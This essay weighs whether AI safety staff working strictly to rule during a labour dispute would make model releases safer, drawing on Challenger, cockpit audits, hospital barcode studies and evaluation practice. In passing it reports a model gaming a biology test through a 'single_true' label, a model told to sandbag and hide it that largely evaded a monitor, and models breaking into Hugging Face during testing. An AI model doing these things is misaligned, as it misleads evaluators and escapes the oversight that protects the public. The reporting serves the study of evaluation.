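In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for organising AI staff. Employees in the United States can organise without waiting for formal recognition. The Alphabet Workers Union already accepts Google's staff there without a general contract with the company, and the law on concerted activity applies equally to members of a group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

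An organised workforce might not use its power to slow releases. A commenter on the forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubts that workers care more about safety than management does. Another, on *Unions for AI safety?*, notes that workers often take action over dangers to themselves but much less often over harms to other people, such as pollution. Safety staff would be a minority in any company-wide union, and their colleagues in product teams might prefer a contract that protected bonuses tied to a launch.

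Recent events weaken this objection but don't remove it. The thousand signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* and the London campaign over military contracts show employees acting on behalf of people outside the company. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a launch on which the value of one's own shares depends. One of the DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry worry more about AI's risk to humanity than about military contracts, and that this worry might be enough to start a union movement in the US. The same employee thought that Anthropic's staff were unusually loyal to their chief executive, but that some were becoming more open to organising because they feared too much centralised power.

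A campaign could also change who works on safety. The same commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* warns that if companies come to see safety-minded applicants as people who generally want to slow things down, hiring teams will start to filter them out. It is illegal in the United States to reject applicants for supporting a union, but a company can ask whether a candidate is "pragmatic" about deadlines, and a rejected candidate would find it very hard to prove why the company asked. The next safety team might then run fewer tests than the one that worked to rule.

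## Would strict rule-following make AI releases safer?

If the tester in the Friday case runs the full week of tests, the company may still release the same model with the same safeguards. The public would then wait a week longer for the model and face the same risk. A later release is safer only if somebody uses the added time to find a problem, fix one, or prepare the people the model could harm.

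When OpenAI held back Astra in the summer of 2026, it used the time to strengthen its safeguards. During one evaluation, Astra had found and used two previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. The company also planned to offer the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more people working on defence. If staff only delay a model for two weeks, and maintainers get neither access to it nor reports of the flaws it finds, they are no better prepared when the delay ends.

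More testing can add risk. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so repeating such a test in a poorly isolated environment could cause the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent.

### Small departures and the Challenger launch

One argument for strict compliance is that it is what safety staff are employed to do. A company that publishes a framework is telling the public what it will do. If a tester reuses old results without disclosing it, the company's statement becomes false, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

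The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger suggests another argument. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA had known about problems with the seals for some time. Engineers kept applying fixes, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such departures "the normalization of deviance".

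A safety team could drift in the same way. It might reuse one old test result for a minor update, see nothing go wrong, and reuse three the next time. Suppose each shortcut has a 1% chance of letting a dangerous model through. After ten shortcuts, there would still be about a 90% chance that none had got through, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the shortcuts were safe. A tester who insists on the full procedure every time prevents this drift.

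But Vaughan's findings only partly support strict rule-following. She expected to find misconduct and picked three controversial episodes that looked like rule violations. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". In one episode, official investigators thought NASA had recklessly waived requirements, when it had used a formal waiver process that staff working to rule would also have followed.

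People at NASA gradually came to accept more damage while still following the rules, and an AI developer could shift its standards in the same way. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, lets the company move an alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable. Insisting on every step of the procedure does not prevent that.

A written record might make AI releases safer. The Thiokol engineers argued against the Challenger launch with data they had previously used to support launches. Those data included a gas leak on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to contradict their theory about cold. According to Aerossurance, the statistician Edward Tufte believes that presenting all the O-ring data would probably have changed the decision. Vaughan also found that reports lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy.

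A tester who writes down every unfinished test helps to prevent this. Anthropic must regularly brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members could ask why the same test was incomplete three times in a row, but only if staff had recorded the problem instead of quietly working around it. DCHAS's *Catching them at it* (2020), a set of slides on workplace safety, describes workers who estimated their exposure to vibration afterwards so that they could finish their jobs, while managers knowingly ignored the practice. It warns that such a gap between rules and practice can undermine trust in an organisation's rules and make people less likely to comply.

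### Do people who skip steps make more mistakes?

Since 1996, trained observers have sat in airline cockpits during ordinary flights and recorded what the crews do. Crews take part voluntarily, and the records are anonymous. James Klinect, whose organisation collects these records, presented results from more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines (Werfelman, 2013, *Intentionally Noncompliant*). Observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Typical examples were running a checklist from memory or leaving out an altitude callout.

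Crews with no deliberate departures made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight. Those with one departure made 3.9, and those with two or more made 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of threats, such as thunderstorms or difficult instructions from controllers, so harder flights probably don't explain the difference. Carelessness or tiredness might, since either could make a crew more likely both to skip a checklist and to make mistakes. Making a tired crew read the checklist aloud would remove the departure but not the tiredness. Klinect also acknowledges that observers have to infer which departures were deliberate.

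Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, report less alarming results from a smaller set of flights, based on 700 observations of US Air Force transport crews between 2019 and 2023. Crews deliberately departed from procedure on 40% of flights, but they mismanaged a departure, for example by leaving it uncorrected, on only 10%. Such mismanagement rarely left the aircraft in an unsafe state. Cord and Powell recommend treating departures as signs of a flawed process. Collecting data on them has led the Air Force command to simplify its checklists.

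Hospitals provide similar evidence. Many require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug. In a study by van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, observers watched Dutch nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. Nurses worked around the system for roughly two thirds of doses, often by not scanning at all. The odds of an error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround. If 5% of properly scanned doses went wrong, tripling the odds would raise the share to about 14%.

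The researchers adjusted for other factors, but a busy shift could still have contributed to both the workarounds and the errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which uses the same observations, found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the morning. A nurse with too many patients may skip the scan and also forget a dose, and omitted doses made up 78% of the errors. In other cases, the patient had no wristband to scan. Following the rule then means fetching a wristband first, which is slow but removes a hazard.

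The airline and hospital findings fit the view that following procedure prevents mistakes, but they can't prove it, because nobody randomly assigned crews or nurses to follow the rules strictly. The crews and nurses also weren't following rules to put pressure on an employer.

### When people keep a system safe by adapting

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes between work as imagined and work as done. In slides for a talk, Hollnagel (2014) says designers assume that inputs are predictable, that people have the resources they need, and that everyone behaves as prescribed. If this were all true, nobody would have to adjust anything. In practice, inputs may be irregular and resources may fall short, so people adapt. An article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary warns against assuming that the imagined version is the correct one.

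*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) argues that organisations that study only failures don't see how everyday actions keep them safe. It recommends keeping most existing safety methods and also studying what goes right. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) objects that Hollnagel's account of conventional safety engineering bears almost no resemblance to what engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson's objection is a good reason not to treat rule-writers as naive, but it doesn't show that staff can work safely without adapting.

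Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 and found the same division. On one view, experts set rules from above and workers stay within them. On the other, competence consists largely of adapting rules to circumstances. Hale and Borys propose drawing on both views and constantly monitoring and revising the rules. For an AI tester, this would mean reporting that a required test no longer works and proposing a better one, instead of silently dropping the old test or running it indefinitely.

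One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra asked the model to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without revealing how many of the five candidates were correct. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff analysed transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the test environment that included the phrase "single_true". The company is retiring the test, partly for this reason. A tester who only ran the test as specified and recorded the score could have followed a rule requiring it and still missed the flaw.

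Testers who spend time on a checklist have less time for discoveries like that one. OpenAI also instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which Astra underperformed. If a future model did this without being told to, repeating the same test would probably produce the same false reassurance, so testers would need to try something new.

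Work-to-rule is worse for safety testing than ordinary strictness, because finding out what a model can do depends on testers doing more than the rules require, such as trying one more prompt or following up an odd answer. If they stop, the evaluation may take longer and find less.

Strict rule-following may also discourage colleagues from raising problems with safety staff. A researcher who notices something strange in a training run can ask a tester about it informally. If every question leads to a formal review that threatens the launch date, the researcher may stop asking, and the tester will hear about the problem later or not at all. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it at an AI developer.

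Strictness could also do little good if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards while the careful company is still testing. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use the rival's, so the delay protects few people. This objection is weak if the delay is two weeks, which would seldom change who releases first, and it doesn't apply if the delayed model is far more capable than anything else on the market.

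### Tyres made during a labour dispute

A work-to-rule is part of a labour dispute, and people in a dispute may do worse work. *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) examines tyres from a Bridgestone/Firestone factory in Decatur, Illinois. In early 1994 the company demanded 12-hour rotating shifts and 30% lower pay for new hires, among other concessions. Workers went on strike that July, the company hired replacements, and the two sides did not settle until December 1996. Of the tyres made at Decatur in 1995, customers had returned one in 400 under warranty by 2000 because the tread had separated.

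Krueger and Mas compared these tyres with others made at Decatur before and after the dispute and with tyres from other factories. Compensation claims, complaints to the safety regulator and Firestone's own engineering tests all showed more failures among tyres made during the dispute. Untrained replacements can't be the whole explanation, because claims were already unusually common for tyres made in early 1994, when the regular workforce was still working. Claims were also high for tyres made in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side.

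The case differs greatly from a work-to-rule at an AI developer. The Decatur workers made the product, whereas safety staff mostly examine one. The Decatur workers also went through a long strike and had to work alongside the people who had replaced them, and nothing suggests that they were following the rules more strictly than usual. Krueger and Mas urge caution in applying their results elsewhere. Still, the finding about early 1994 suggests that resentment can reduce care before anyone walks out. A resentful tester could complete every required evaluation without much thought, and the report would look the same as a careful tester's.

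### Does the motive matter?

Two testers might insist on the same required week of tests and carry them out equally well. One believes the results could change the release decision. The other wants to delay the launch until management agrees to a pay rise, but tells the manager the company needs the results.

Both testers produce the same data, so the public benefits equally. But the one who wants a pay rise has deceived the manager, who might spend money on speeding up the tests when a conversation about pay would have ended the delay. The manager could tell the testers apart by offering a quicker way to get the same evidence, such as more computing power or help from another team, because the sincere tester has every reason to accept and the other would need an excuse to refuse.

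Some motives fall between these two. A tester who fears that a model will escape its developer's control might use a rule about biology tests to delay its release by a week. The tester wants safety, but executives will spend that week studying biology results while nobody examines the actual worry. Stating the worry in the report would be more honest and probably more useful.

Staff who openly declare a work-to-rule avoid the lie. The British railway unions did this in 1972, and the court still ruled against them, partly because it objected to them using the rules to cause disruption. Also, if staff openly work to rule, win a pay rise and then go back to skipping the tests, they show that they thought the tests were dispensable, and management can remind them of that the next time they object to a release.

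A demand for more testers or longer deadlines avoids this problem, because meeting it makes the rule easier to follow. The air traffic controllers' campaign of 1968, for example, won funding for more staff. Staff who make such a demand have a good answer to the charge of bad faith, and they can add that management's own interest in launching on time may affect how it interprets the test results.

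Trust in the findings is harder to protect. United's mechanics reported some defects as trivial as chipped paint during their slowdown, and nobody could tell from the total how many faults were serious. If testers mark ten evaluations as inconclusive during a pay campaign, a board may take an alarming eleventh result less seriously. Executives could also dismiss an unwelcome finding as a bargaining tactic, perhaps long after the dispute ends.

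The cockpit observations work because airlines and pilots keep them apart from disputes. Management and the pilots' association sponsor them jointly, and Aero Crew News' *Data mining the operation* stresses that pilots need to know the information will be used only to improve operations. Safety staff who work to rule could limit the damage by writing down beforehand which tests they will run and what results would satisfy them, and by keeping their demands out of the safety report. Even so, outsiders would have to trust that the dispute had not influenced the findings.

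### When is it worth repeating a test on the final version?

Developers often keep training a model while testers examine it, so a test of an early version can miss an ability that the model gains later. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives results for a "near-final" version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives results for the deployed version unless otherwise stated, although outside testers had only an early snapshot. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, with running their final safety tests on the versions they released.

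*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an AI model, describes an unusually thorough release procedure. Staff manually test every release candidate, and whoever decides on the release receives the full results and a recommendation from the safety lead. For malicious uses, staff also test copies of the model with the tendency to refuse removed, to check that a dangerous ability is absent and not just hidden by refusals.

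The main reason to repeat the tests is that only the final version reaches users. Without a rule, somebody has to judge whether the latest changes are too small to matter, often close to a launch date, and such judgements are prone to the drift that Vaughan described. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that promised new tests before any "major updates" without giving specifics. It recommends scheduling tests by elapsed time and by the growth in computing power used for training. People who want to ship the model would then have less say in whether it needs another test.

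Repeating every test can also be wasteful. *Scope of testing*, an extract from OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, explains that the changes after the near-final version were incremental and included better formatting and instruction following. OpenAI decided its earlier results still applied. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Fable 5, an already examined model that was at least as capable overall.

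Astra's biology results show how to judge whether repeating a test could change anything. OpenAI already treated the model as High, so another high score on the tests for that level would not have led to stricter safeguards. On one test for the Critical level, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell package, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. A new generation of model barely changed the score, so a few days of late adjustments would be unlikely to raise it past the threshold unless they involved biology or gave the model new tools.

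Testing the final version can mislead people. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90%. Late safety training that makes a model refuse more often would lower the unadjusted score without removing the knowledge. A tester who followed the rule literally and compared only unadjusted scores might conclude that the model had become less capable. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing versions under matched test conditions, which here would include treating refusals the same way.

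A simple calculation can help with the decision. Let *p* be the chance that late changes pushed the model over a threshold, *d* the chance that a repeat would detect this, *H* the expected harm that the company would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the delay. The repeat is worth doing if *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that repeating the tests takes six days and the delay costs $30 million. Suppose also that the repeat would detect a crossing 80% of the time, and that detection would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm. The repeat is then worth its cost if *p*, the probability of a crossing, is above 3.75%. After a formatting change, *p* might be 0.5%, so the expected benefit would be $4 million, less than the cost of the delay. The expected benefit would rise to $80 million if *p* were 10%, as it might be after a new round of training on hacking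 tasks.

Nobody can know these numbers precisely, and management and staff both have reasons to bias them. Delay costs the company money, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm, so management may set *p* too low. Staff who want a delay for other reasons may set it too high. Agreeing in advance on which kinds of change require a full repeat would reduce both temptations.

Making the repeat tests quicker and easier to run would also help, and testers who want the evidence should welcome it. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* proposes a team of one to three people who would run a large set of existing tests, almost automatically, on major models released without a substantive system card. A developer could run a similar set overnight on each final version, and repeat the full tests only if a score moved noticeably or the late training touched a dangerous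 subject.

The six days might also be better spent on a test nobody has run yet. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model carries out tasks as an agent. OpenAI released the model with that question only partly answered. It would probably have learned more from another week of those tests than from a second round of biology questions.
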